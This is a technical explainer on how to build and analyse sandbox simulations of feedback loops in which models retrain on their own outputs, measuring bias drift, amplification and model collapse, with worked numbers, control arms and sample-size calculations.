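# Sandbox simulation of feedback loops: testing how bias changes when a model is trained on its own outputs

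## What a feedback-loop sandbox is and what it measures

A feedback-loop sandbox is a closed test setting for studying how a model's biases change when its own outputs become training data. Researchers train a model, let it produce outputs on simulated or archived data, build the next training set partly from those outputs, and train again, measuring a chosen bias in each round. The cycle affects no real applicants, patients or users. A regulatory sandbox is an unrelated legal scheme that lets a company try a new product on real customers under an authority's supervision.

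Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe a simple loop of this kind. A company trains an image tagger on public photographs and the tags that people gave them. Some users then let the tagger label their new photographs and post the results, while others go on tagging by hand. Later the company scrapes the web again and trains a new tagger on data that includes the old tagger's tags. If the old tagger tended to call female doctors nurses, the new training data includes that mistake as though a person had made it. Google researchers worried about such a loop in practice and began watermarking their translation system's output for fear that the system would train on its own translations.

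The tagger example can illustrate most of the subject's vocabulary. One turn of the cycle (train, deploy, collect the outputs, build the next training set) is a generation, and a complete run of generations from one starting point is a lineage. The tags that people still write by hand are fresh human data. The bias metric is the number researchers track across generations, such as the share of women in medical dress whom the tagger labels as nurses. Any change in that number is drift, and drift that enlarges an existing bias is amplification.

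In Taori and Hashimoto's formal version, the first tagger learns from n₀ human-labelled examples. Each later generation keeps all earlier data and adds m new examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the latest tagger, so after t generations the set holds n₀ + t(m + k) examples. Amplification is the absolute difference between the bias metric's average under human labels and its average under the tagger's labels. The set-up assumes that the tagger never changes which photographs people take, which is reasonable for tagging but false for many other loops.

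### How outputs get back into the data

Besides labels, a model's outputs can affect later training through inputs, outcomes and ratings. Generated text and images become new inputs. For example, a model writes an article, the article goes online, and a later model trains on it as a sample of ordinary writing. A model's decisions also influence outcomes that are later used as training data. When a recommender puts a video at the top of the page, the user is more likely to click it, and the click then counts as evidence that the user likes such videos. Ratings are used in preference training, which pushes a model towards outputs that a person or an automated judge chose over others.

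The last route depends on which people keep using the system. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. Some of them stop using it, so the training data then comes mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. Wang, Cai and colleagues, in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, describe the same mechanism for language models, where a badly served group sends fewer queries.

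*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) groups several of these routes as "model-induced distribution shifts" and sorts them by what the model does. It uses the term "performative prediction" when predictions turn into outcomes and future labels, or "fairness feedback loop" if the result entrenches discrimination. Model collapse can occur when generated outputs become new inputs. Disparity amplification occurs when poor service makes a marginalised group leave. These shifts can happen together, for instance when one model labels the images that another generated.

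Pagan and colleagues instead study automated decisions, such as loans, admissions and recommendations, and distinguish five feedback loops by which part of the process the decision alters. They checked this classification against 24 papers.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | A group with low college admission rates stops applying | Representation |
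| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training set | A lender observes repayment only on loans it granted | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

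Representation bias means that the dataset does not match the population. Measurement bias means that the recorded proxies are less accurate for one group than for another. Historical bias means that the records are accurate but describe people who were already treated unfairly in earlier decisions.

The image tagger is closest to the ML model loop, though most examples of that loop are systems that see results only for the people they selected. Neither scheme has a separate entry for ratings. This gap matters because preference training uses ratings, and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a study of models trained repeatedly on model-made data, reports that continual preference training was the only regime it covered in which a model could become meaningfully more biased while still appearing to work.

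Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. If every case enters the dataset with its true outcome, regardless of the model's decision, the data grow and the model changes, but its decisions do not affect its later training data. Several loops can also run at once, and a lending system can contain all five. People may also respond deliberately, creating what Pagan and colleagues call adversarial loops. If applicants study for an admissions test and become better prepared, they create an individual loop; if studying raises only their scores, it is a feature loop.

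A feedback loop can also reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender starts with data that understate one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks correct the data, and after 50,000 steps the error is almost gone.

### Skewed data, exaggeration, amplification and collapse

A skewed result after ten generations can have several different causes. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate part of the problem with photographs of female health workers that give no clue whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people tagged the women in 300 such photographs as 200 nurses, 99 doctors and one midwife, but the hospital's staff list shows that only 150 are nurses.

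**Bias already in the data** is the difference between the 67% of tags that are "nurse" and the 50% that should be. It exists before any model is trained, and a model doesn't necessarily increase it. For example, a tagger that assigns tags at random, in the proportions of its training data, will label about 67% of new photographs as nurses. Each later model trained on the previous model's tags will, on average, do the same.

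**Amplification within one training step** is a property of a single model. A tagger designed to be right as often as possible will label all of these women as nurses, because that is the best guess for each one. The share rises from 67% to 100% before any of the tagger's output is added to a dataset. Another tagger might overshoot its training data by only 5 points, labeling 72% as nurses. That overshoot is its calibration error. If it is retrained ten times on the original human tags, it will label 72% as nurses each time.

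**Amplification across generations** occurs only when models train on earlier models' outputs. If each tagger learns only from its predecessor's tags, with the same 5-point overshoot, the first four taggers label 72, 77, 82 and 87% as nurses. The overshoot stays constant, but each tagger starts from more skewed data than the one before it.

**Model collapse** shows up in the loss of rare tags, such as "midwife", which makes up 1 in 300 tags here. If the faithful tagger, which has no overshoot, draws 300 new tags, the chance that none of them is "midwife" is (299/300)³⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the tag has vanished, it cannot return unless fresh human data supply it. The balance of nurses and doctors may be unchanged even when this happens.

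The same luck also moves the nurse share, at first by about 2.7 percentage points per generation (one standard deviation), so a rise from 67 to 72% in a single lineage proves little. Without fresh human data, the faithful tagger's lineage must eventually give everyone the same tag. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chance of ending on a given value equals its share in the original data, so two thirds of lineages end with only nurses, and nearly all the rest with only doctors. The average nurse share over many lineages is still 67%, although each one has lost all variety. Researchers therefore have to repeat whole lineages and look at their spread as well as their average.

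### The meaning of model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set, so the later models represent reality inaccurately. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

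They trace the process to three kinds of error that compound over generations. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite sample can miss rare events, as with the midwife. It disappears as the sample size approaches infinity. A second error can arise when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. The learning procedure can add a third, even when the data and model are adequate. Their mathematical argument that collapse is inevitable covers the case where each generation learns only from the previous generation's data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a later analysis of models that learn from one another, concludes that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from stable sources.

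The term "collapse" is now used well beyond its first definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 publications and found eight definitions in use, including any rise in error on real data, error that grows without bound, and the disappearance of rare cases. The definition used can determine whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

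Even the textbook example fails in two distinct ways. A bell curve is fitted to data, a new curve is fitted to a sample drawn from the first, and the process repeats. The spread shrinks towards zero while the centre drifts ever further from the truth, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting centre drives the error to infinity. Anyone studying bias has reason to distinguish the two failures, since a bias metric may track the centre without measuring what happens to rare cases.

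There is some evidence that amplification and collapse can occur separately in practice. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) simulated a loop with 100,000 samples per generation, enough to make sampling error negligible. They fitted a first model to lopsided data with an average of 0.6, then switched to symmetrical data with an average of 0.5. In each generation, they gave extra weight to the regions that the previous model favoured. Over ten generations, the fitted curve moved back towards 0.6, but without the weighting it did not move. This shows that bias can grow without sampling error, but the growth came from the weighting the researchers added, so the result is weak evidence about how real training behaves. The curve also became narrower, which would count as collapse under some of the eight definitions.

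In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran an experiment closer to practice, retraining a small language model on professional biographies it had partly written. After one generation, its gender gap in recognising occupations rose from 13.18 to 15.84, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed (42.14 to 41.97). In another run, which used a different prompting method for the biographies, the MMLU score fell to 24.63 after five generations, about what guessing would achieve on a four-option test. The gender gap was then 13.45, close to its starting value.

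### Bias as a number

In a sandbox, bias is whatever statistical quantity the researchers chose to track. For classifiers it is often the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model recognises a true case:

gap = P(ŷ = 1 | A = 0, y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | A = 1, y = 1)

Here y is the true label, ŷ the model's prediction and A the group. A hiring model that selects 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women has a gap of 10 percentage points.

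The true label has to come from outside the loop. Wyllie and colleagues found that classifiers looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when judged by their predecessors' labels, even as they got worse when judged against the original data. Proskurina and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on human-written biographies held back from training. The measured bias also depends on which human source is used as the reference. The faithful tagger shows no bias when measured against its training tags, but a 17-point bias when measured against the staff list.

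Measuring a gap does not establish whether it is unjust. Human labels may record discrimination, as when arrests are used to measure crime in places where the police arrest some groups more readily. Metrics can also conflict, since giving two groups equal shares of a favourable label can widen a gap in error rates measured against the old labels. Wyllie and colleagues intervened in their loops on behalf of marginalised groups, but they decline to claim that better scores amount to equity or justice.

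### Why simulate a loop

Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues observe in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) that people have often uncovered an AI system's biases only several years after deployment, when institutions may depend on the system and find it costly to replace. By then, its outputs may also be in its successors' training data.

Researchers also can't rerun five years of a real credit market without the feedback loop, or repeat those years twenty times to separate chance from a systematic effect. On the open web, it is often hard even to tell which text a model wrote. In a sandbox, researchers know the origin of every example, can set the amount of fresh human data, and can restart from the same point. The drawback is that the simulated users and institutions behave as the designers assumed.

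Researchers who don't measure how bias changes usually extrapolate. In a toy model by Bohdal and colleagues, bias compounds at an amplification rate β per round. They expect β to exceed 1 because models have exaggerated the biases in their training data, so they are inferring growth across generations from exaggeration within one training step. A sandbox can instead estimate β for a particular loop. It was below 1 in the recommender whose records improved with every click.

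## How to build and run a sandbox, step by step

A sandbox is a program with one loop inside another. The inner loop runs the generations of a single lineage, and the outer loop starts new lineages from scratch.

```
for each arm:                         # the loop under study, and its controls
  repeat R times:                     # R separate lineages
    D = draw starting data
    M = train(base model, D)          # generation 0
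    measure(M, held-out human data)
    for t = 1 to T:                   # T generations
      X = draw new inputs
      Y = outputs of M on X           # sample, or take the likeliest
      Z = outcomes(X, Y)              # clicks, repayments, ratings; or simply Y
      S = filter(X, Z)
      H = draw fresh human data
      D = S + H                       # replacement;  accumulation: D + S + H
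      M = train(base model, D)        # restarted;    continued: train(M, D)
      measure(M, held-out human data)
```

Almost every line involves a choice that can change the result.

1. State the real loop that the sandbox should imitate. For the image tagger, a usable statement would be that a third of new photographs carry the tagger's own tags, people tag the rest, and once a year the company trains a new tagger on everything it has ever scraped. This settles the share of fresh human data (two thirds of each year's additions), the choice of accumulation, and the length of a generation. Where nobody knows the true share, researchers can try several. Taori and Hashimoto ran their image experiments twice, with the model labelling 50% or 80% of each round's new examples. The statement should also name the bias metric and the smallest change in it that would matter. Anyone who picks these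 after seeing the results can usually find some metric that moved.

2. Choose the starting data and model, and set the test data aside. Long loops use up a lot of data, so the "real" data in published sandboxes are often synthetic. Taori and Hashimoto drew on five million images from an image generator. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This does little harm if no model in the loop made the data, though the results then describe drift away from that source, not from human writing. Wyllie and colleagues trained a generator on real images to get an endless supply. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it got the balance of classes so wrong that the classifiers performed close to chance from the start. Researchers should therefore compare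 such a source with the archived data before they run anything.

The starting data can be even, which isolates the effect of the loop, or skewed, which is closer to most real datasets and contains a bias that can grow. Proskurina and colleagues cut their biographies down to equal numbers for each of 28 professions, because an imbalance can cause collapse by itself. In one experiment, Taori and Hashimoto made dogs half of all images, nine times as many as any other class. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) made both versions of one dataset in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* by colouring handwritten digits red, blue and green, either evenly or unevenly across the digits.

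3. Deploy the model and collect its outputs. The main choice is whether to sample from the model's probabilities, like the faithful tagger, or to take the likeliest output each time. Language models also allow settings in between. At a temperature of 1 the program samples from the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the likelier words. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 in a replacement loop, the error on test data rose faster. Proskurina and colleagues picked 0.9 because it gave the best compromise between variety and resemblance to human text. That is a sensible way to get good synthetic text, but a sandbox that imitates a particular product should use the product's own setting.

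4. Turn the outputs into outcomes. In a loop of tags or articles there is nothing to do, since the output itself enters the data. In a loop of decisions or ratings, the researchers have to write a rule for how people respond, and this is usually the least certain part of the sandbox. Wyllie and colleagues modelled the withdrawal of badly served groups by drawing human data in proportion to the last classifier's predictions. If the classifier mostly rejected members of a minority, the minority members in the next batch mostly carried the unfavourable label. In the preference-training experiments of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, simulated users always preferred the latest model's answers to those of the original model. The researchers thus chose the direction of the push in advance. Such an experiment can establish how far a model moves under that push, but not whether real users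 would supply it.

A simulation can also contain information that a real system would lack. A simulated lending program, for example, can record whether each refused applicant would have repaid, which a real lender never learns. Researchers should keep those outcomes out of the training set and use them only to measure bias.

5. Select or filter the new examples. Companies rarely train on everything they collect, so a loop without a filter may be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues tried two filters. In one, people removed images that were easy to recognise as generated. In the other, the program discarded the images with the worst scores from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and from the previous generation's classifier. Filtering can raise quality, but a filter built from a model in the loop is another route for bias. Suppose a batch has 800 images of a majority group and 200 of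 a minority, and the classifier is less certain about the minority. If the filter removes 120 majority and 80 minority images, the minority's share falls from 20% to 15% in one generation, even if the generator was perfectly balanced. Recording each group's share before and after the filter would reveal this.

6. Build the next training set. Under replacement with no fresh human data, the human share drops to zero after one round. Under accumulation, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, it falls only gradually towards zero. If every batch is as large as the original dataset, the human share after t generations is 1/(t + 1), or a tenth after nine. When people also add m examples per round and the model adds k, the share is

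   (n₀ + tm) / (n₀ + t(m + k)).

In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, n₀ was 50,000, m was 1,000 and k was 4,000. The formula gives a human share of 28% after 90 rounds, falling toward 20% with further rounds. In one intermediate design, Zhang and colleagues kept generated images in a queue that held up to three generations and dropped the oldest batch when the queue was full.

Accumulation keeps the old data and also makes the training set larger. To separate these effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, but more slowly than under ordinary replacement, so the amount of data explained only part of the difference. Taori and Hashimoto instead kept the training set size fixed by training each new model on a random 50,000 examples from the growing pool, and found more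 amplification than with the full pool.

Fresh human data keep a loop close to the population they come from, even if it is the wrong one. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if every round's real data come from the same biased sample, the loop converges on the biased distribution as fast as it would otherwise converge on the true one. Human text can also enter through the prompts. Proskurina and colleagues began many of their synthetic biographies with the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real one. With prompts of that length, the model wrote only about 52% of the average biography, so nearly half of the seemingly synthetic training set was human text.

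7. Retrain. In a restarted loop, one generation can affect the next only through the data. In a continued loop it also passes on its weights, so small changes can build up inside the model. Restarting resembles a company that builds each new product from the same base model, and continuing resembles one that keeps updating a deployed model. The choice can decide the result: in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, the amplification seen in continued preference training mostly disappeared when each generation restarted. The exact restart point also matters. Proskurina and colleagues describe theirs in one place as the original base model and in another as the model already trained on human biographies, and the two differ by a full round of training.

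A smaller choice is whether to search for new training settings in each generation. Taori and Hashimoto did so each time the dataset grew, as a company probably would. Proskurina and colleagues kept the settings fixed, which makes generations easier to compare. Anyone who does search should not use the held-out test data to choose the settings.

8. Measure the new model on held-out human data, using the same test set in every generation and every arm. It costs little to record the bias of the training set as well. With both figures, researchers can calculate each generation's calibration error.

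9. Repeat for a number of generations fixed in advance. Published sandboxes vary a lot here: Zhang and colleagues ran 4 or 10 generations, Taori and Hashimoto between 13 and 90, and Wyllie and colleagues 40 on simple digits but only 5 to 10 on faces. Wyllie and colleagues ended the face experiments once the shift had appeared, to save cost and carbon emissions. That is understandable, but stopping when an effect appears makes it look more reliable than it is, and leaves open whether it would have levelled off. More generations are not automatically more realistic either. A company that retrains once a year gets through only five generations in five years.

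### What to measure

A model that sorts cases into C classes, such as professions, has one equal-opportunity gap per class, written g_c(t) for class c in generation t.

Averaging these gaps over the classes can hide nearly all of the bias. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on human biographies recognised male pastors 44 points more often than female pastors, and female interior designers 30 points more often than male ones. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, and the plain average over all 28 professions is only about 2 points. The root mean square avoids the cancellation by squaring each gap first:

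G(t) = √[ (1/C) Σ_c g_c(t)² ].

It comes to 13.18 for the same model. Squaring lets large gaps dominate, and pastors and interior designers alone supply 58% of the squared total. It also removes the sign, so G cannot show whether a gap widened or reversed and then grew. Chance errors in the test raise G as well. If a class has 50 test cases from each group and the model recognises 80% of both, the measured gap will still typically be about 8 points in either direction. With classes of that size, a model with no gaps would have a G of around 8. Researchers can estimate this floor by shuffling the group labels in the test set many times and recomputing G. They should also report the individual gaps, or at least the largest one, as Zhang and colleagues do under the name "maximum disparity".

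In symbols, drift after t generations is

Δ(t) = B(t) − B(0),

where B is the chosen bias metric. With a signed metric, the drift is amplification when Δ has the same sign as B(0). With G, which is never negative, any increase means larger gaps overall.

The measured growth in bias depends heavily on the baseline. Taori and Hashimoto measured amplification against the human labels. In one of their experiments, people had labelled 70% of the subjects in certain images as female, the first model (generation zero) labelled 90% as female, and the model after 16 rounds of feedback labelled 97%. The bias grew by 27 points relative to the human labels but by only 7 relative to generation zero. Both numbers are useful, but only the 7 points are drift, because the other 20 were there before any model trained on another's output. The loop could have added at most 10 points, since the share cannot exceed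 100%.

Researchers should also decide in advance which generation's score will determine whether bias was amplified. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* classed a run as amplifying if its score rose at least 15 points out of 100 above generation zero in any cycle from the fourth onwards. The 15-point margin guards against noise in the scoring, but each additional cycle makes it more likely that a score will exceed the margin by chance. Comparing only the final generation with generation zero avoids this added risk.

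The sandbox should also measure quality alongside bias, for example by accuracy on the held-out human data, because a model that has degraded to random guessing shows no gap between the two groups.

### Why perplexity on the current training set misleads

Perplexity is a common quality measure for language models. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each token in a text:

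PPL = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ].

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is normally better, but only when comparing results on the same text.

Tracking only perplexity can make a model seem to be improving when it is getting worse on other measures. Proskurina and colleagues computed perplexity on each generation's own training data. In their continued loop, it improved from 16.07 to 10.55 over five generations, while the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 42 to 32 and the gender gap grew from 13.18 to 19.38.

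Perplexity probably fell for two reasons. First, the text became easier to predict, because model-written text tends to lose rare words and unusual turns of phrase. In the extreme case, a text that repeats one word forever has a perplexity close to 1. Second, the model had already trained on the text used to score it. Perplexity also fell in the control arm that trained repeatedly on the same human biographies, from 16.07 to 12.01, so synthetic text can't be the whole explanation.

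Scoring every generation of the model on the same held-out human text fixes this. To judge the generated text itself, researchers can have the original model score it, but a long repetitive passage will get a misleadingly low perplexity because its beginning makes the rest easy to predict. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* deals with this by calculating perplexity in short blocks, each scored without access to earlier text.

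### The control arms

A rising bias metric in the main arm has several possible explanations besides feedback, and each control arm tests one of them.

The human-only arm trains as many times as the main arm and on the same amount of data, but its training set never includes model output, so it measures the effect of repeated training itself. It has to match the main arm's other choices, so if the loop is continued, the control must be too. In Proskurina and colleagues' human-only arm, MMLU scores also fell, while the gender gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points. This suggests that repeated training caused much of the main arm's loss of knowledge but not its wider gender gap.

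Another arm runs the full loop starting with no bias on the chosen metric. Single lineages will drift away from zero by chance, but their average should stay near it. If the average moves steadily in one direction, something in the sandbox is causing the shift, perhaps the filter or the generator that supplies the inputs. The cause need not be a mistake, since Wyllie and colleagues found that loops can create unfairness even from unbiased datasets, but the shift is not amplification of a bias in the starting data. The metric in this arm has to be signed because chance moves a gap away from zero in either direction, which tends to raise its absolute value or root mean square even without a systematic cause.

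Balanced data won't produce an unbiased starting point if the base model is already biased. Proskurina and colleagues' model had a root-mean-square gap of 10.32 before it trained on any biographies from their dataset. An arbitrary attribute, like the colours Zhang and colleagues gave their digits, is safer than gender or race because a base model is unlikely to associate it with the labels.

The last arm adds a known push to test whether the sandbox can detect it. In the tagger example, the researchers could change enough "doctor" tags to "nurse" in every generation to raise the nurse share by 5 points before retraining. With replacement and a faithful tagger, the measured share should then rise by about 5 points per generation until it nears 100%. With accumulation, the expected rise is smaller because the older tags dilute the change. If the measurements don't show roughly the expected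 rise, a flat line in the main arm is only weak evidence that the bias is stable. The push should be about as large as the smallest effect that matters, because detecting a much larger push wouldn't show that the sandbox can detect an effect of that size.

The push has to enter in every generation, as it did in the simulation by Wang, Wu and colleagues. Starting with a biased model is not a substitute, because that bias may fade in a real loop, and a flat result could then be correct.

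### How many lineages to run

The sample size is the number of lineages, not the number of measurements, because each generation starts from the errors of the one before. For the faithful tagger, which draws 300 tags at a time, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 8.5 points across lineages after ten generations, so a single lineage can climb from 67% to 75% by chance and look like a steady trend.

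The number of lineages then follows from an ordinary comparison of two averages. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the formula

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d² ≈ 16 s² / d²,

where n is the number of lineages per arm, s is the standard deviation of the final measurement across lineages, and d is the difference between arms that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended memorising the short version for crude estimates.

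If the standard deviation across lineages is 5 points and the effect of interest is also 5 points, each arm needs about 16 lineages. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises an exact calculation when the answer is below about 30 per group, and here the exact calculation gives 17. Detecting an effect of 2.5 points would take about 64 lineages per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

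Most published sandboxes use far fewer lineages. Taori and Hashimoto used three random seeds, and Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment three times. With three lineages per arm and a spread of 5 points, an exact calculation gives 80% power only for effects of about 15 points or more. Three runs may be enough to detect a large effect, but a finding of "no significant change" is then very weak evidence that a loop is safe.

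If the push is steady, running each lineage for more generations can reduce the number of lineages needed. Suppose a tagger adds 1 point of bias per generation, again with 300 tags each time. After one generation, the effect is 1 point against a spread of 2.7, and the rule gives 119 lineages per arm. After five generations, the effect is 5 points against a spread of 6.1, and 24 lineages per arm are enough. After ten, 12 are enough. The effect grows in proportion to the number of generations, while chance variation grows roughly with the square root of that number. If the push fades after the first few generations, this advantage disappears, and additional generations mostly add noise.

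Every new lineage should start from a newly trained generation zero. If all the lineages branch from one starting model, the spread between them doesn't reflect the effects of that model's peculiarities, because they all share them. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 reruns that reused the original starting model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it.

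One valid way to save runs is to train a new generation zero for each pair of lineages and send one copy into the main arm and the other into a control. Peculiarities of the starting model then affect both lineages and partly cancel when the two are compared. If the final measurements within pairs have correlation ρ, the experiment needs about 16(1 − ρ)s²/d² pairs. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 16 pairs to 8 by this formula, or to 10 by the exact calculation. The analysis has to compare the two members of each pair rather than treat the arms as independent.

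It is hard to know s before the experiment. A pilot can estimate it, but small pilots are unreliable. If five pilot lineages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 3 to 14, assuming roughly normal results. At the upper end, detecting the same 5-point effect would take more than 100 lineages per arm. Ten pilot lineages narrow the interval to about 3.4 to 9.1. It seems sensible to plan for a spread somewhat above the pilot's estimate, and to use models small enough to make the extra lineages practical. Four arms with 17 lineages of ten generations require 680 training runs, not counting generation zero.

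The calculation also concerns averages, and a loop that is harmless on average may occasionally run away. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports amplification in 12 of 270 runs (4.4%) of one training method. Those runs used different settings, so this rate doesn't cleanly measure how often amplification happens by chance. But if each lineage had a 4.4% probability of amplifying, a set of 16 would show no amplification about 48% of the time, and researchers would need 66 lineages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

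## What mathematics predicts about drift and amplification

For the simplest loops, a few lines of algebra predict what a sandbox should find. Researchers can use these cases to check a new sandbox and to see which of its settings will decide the result. Suppose a dataset holds two kinds of example, and p is the share of one of them. From one generation to the next,

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + push + noise.

Noise comes from drawing a finite sample, and it averages to zero over many lineages. A push is any systematic movement, such as a tagger's 5-point overshoot. Bigger samples reduce the noise but don't change a fixed push, which explains much of the disagreement about model collapse.

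### Chance alone

Take a faithful model with no push. It learns from 100 examples, 30 of them from a minority, and generates 100 new ones, from which alone its successor learns. The expected minority share stays at 30% in every generation, but diversity does not last. A convenient measure of diversity is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two randomly chosen examples differ in kind. With n examples per generation,

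E[pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (1 − 1/n) pₜ(1 − pₜ),

because the sampling variance, pₜ(1 − pₜ)/n, comes off the product each time. With n = 100, every generation removes 1% of the remaining diversity on average. After 50 generations 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, is left, and the measure has fallen from 0.21 to 0.127. The missing 0.083 reappears as variance between lineages, which by then differ from one another by about 29 points (one standard deviation).

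Like the faithful tagger's lineages, each of these ends with only one kind, and seven in ten lose the minority. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) prove that lineages lock in like this for a broad class of statistical models, the exponential families, when each model fits its predecessor's outputs by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable). They describe the result as amplifying the initial biases. This fits the typical lineage, which ends up all majority, but the average across lineages doesn't change, so the cause is chance drift rather than a steady push.

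Schaeffer and colleagues point out that lock-in can take a very long time. The expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. With two kinds of output, the constant of proportionality is about 2, which gives 122 generations in this example. They argue that humanity could train trillions of models on the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text before noticing the onset of total collapse.

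A model can avoid total collapse and still lose rare kinds of material, though. How long a rare kind survives depends on how many examples of it there are, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Under pure resampling, a kind with ten examples has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations, whether the dataset holds a million examples or a trillion. With a single example, the chance is 84%. These figures suit a list of tags better than prose, because a language model can produce sentences it never saw. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose some rare material and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

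### Sharpened outputs

Many systems favour their likelier outputs, and this adds a push. In the extreme case of the tagger that always picks the likeliest tag, a two-thirds majority of nurses becomes 100% in one step. Lowering the sampling temperature does the same thing gradually. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write the effect of a temperature T as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. With two tags, this simply raises the odds to the power 1/T:

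pₜ₊₁/(1 − pₜ₊₁) = [pₜ/(1 − pₜ)]^(1/T).

At T = 0.8 the exponent is 1.25. If the odds start at 2 to 1 and we ignore noise, five successive models label 70, 75, 79, 84 and 89% of the women as nurses. An even split would stay even on average, but any chance departure from it would grow.

The calculation assumes that the photographs give no clue to the woman's job. If every photograph made the job obvious, the model would be nearly certain each time, and sharpening would change almost nothing, even with the same two-thirds majority overall. How much sharpening amplifies the majority depends on how uncertain the model is about individual cases, so a researcher cannot predict it from the overall share alone.

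Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At 1.25, the two-thirds majority falls to 56% after five generations. High temperatures can also introduce bias, since a tag that correctly applies to 1% of photographs would rise to 18% over the same five generations.

Marchi and colleagues study these dynamics for a model that keeps all its old data and adds its new outputs. For a sufficiently accurate learner, any temperature below 1 leads almost every starting point towards a single dominant output. Any temperature above 1 leads to a state in which some outputs have vanished and the rest are about equally likely. The original distribution can survive only at a temperature of exactly 1, and even then it shifts randomly, by less when the initial dataset is larger. Keeping old data slows the process. If each model adds a batch as large as the original dataset, the fifth tagger at T = 0.8 labels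 76% as nurses instead of 89%.

### Fresh human data

Fresh human data pull the loop back towards its starting point in every generation. Suppose that a share h of each training set is new human data and the rest comes from the latest model. Let eₜ be the excess bias of model t over the human data, and let δ be the calibration error. Then

eₜ = (1 − h) eₜ₋₁ + δ.

The excess stops growing when the human data remove as much as the model adds, that is, when he = δ. So the steady excess is

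e = δ/h.

If each generation adds an error δ of 2 points, the excess bias settles at 10 points when models label 80% of the data and at 4 points when they label half. At 80%, it reaches 7.4 points after five retrainings. With no human data there is no steady state, and the bias climbs by δ per generation until it reaches its limit.

Taori and Hashimoto derive the same ceiling for a loop that keeps all its data. Let bₜ be the excess in the training set, which has nₜ examples. Of these, m are new human examples with no expected excess, k are new model-labelled examples with an excess of at most bₜ₋₁ + δ, and the others are old examples with an excess of bₜ₋₁. Therefore

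bₜ ≤ [(nₜ − m) bₜ₋₁ + kδ] / nₜ.

If bₜ₋₁ is no larger than kδ/m, the right-hand side is no larger than kδ/m either. The excess starts at zero, so it can never pass that value. The model trained on the data adds at most another δ, which brings the bound to

(m + k)/m × δ.

Since m/(m + k) is the human share of the new data, this is δ/h again.

The ceiling is the same, but accumulation approaches it far more slowly. Suppose again that every model adds 2 points, in a loop that starts with 50,000 human examples and adds 5,000 per round. After 90 rounds the dataset is ten times its original size. The model's excess is then about 4.9 of the possible 10 points when models label 80% of new examples, and 3.4 of the possible 4 when they label half. In the first case, the dataset would have to grow about 32-fold before its own excess reached half its limit. A curve that has nearly flattened by the last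 round of a sandbox may therefore still be far below its ceiling.

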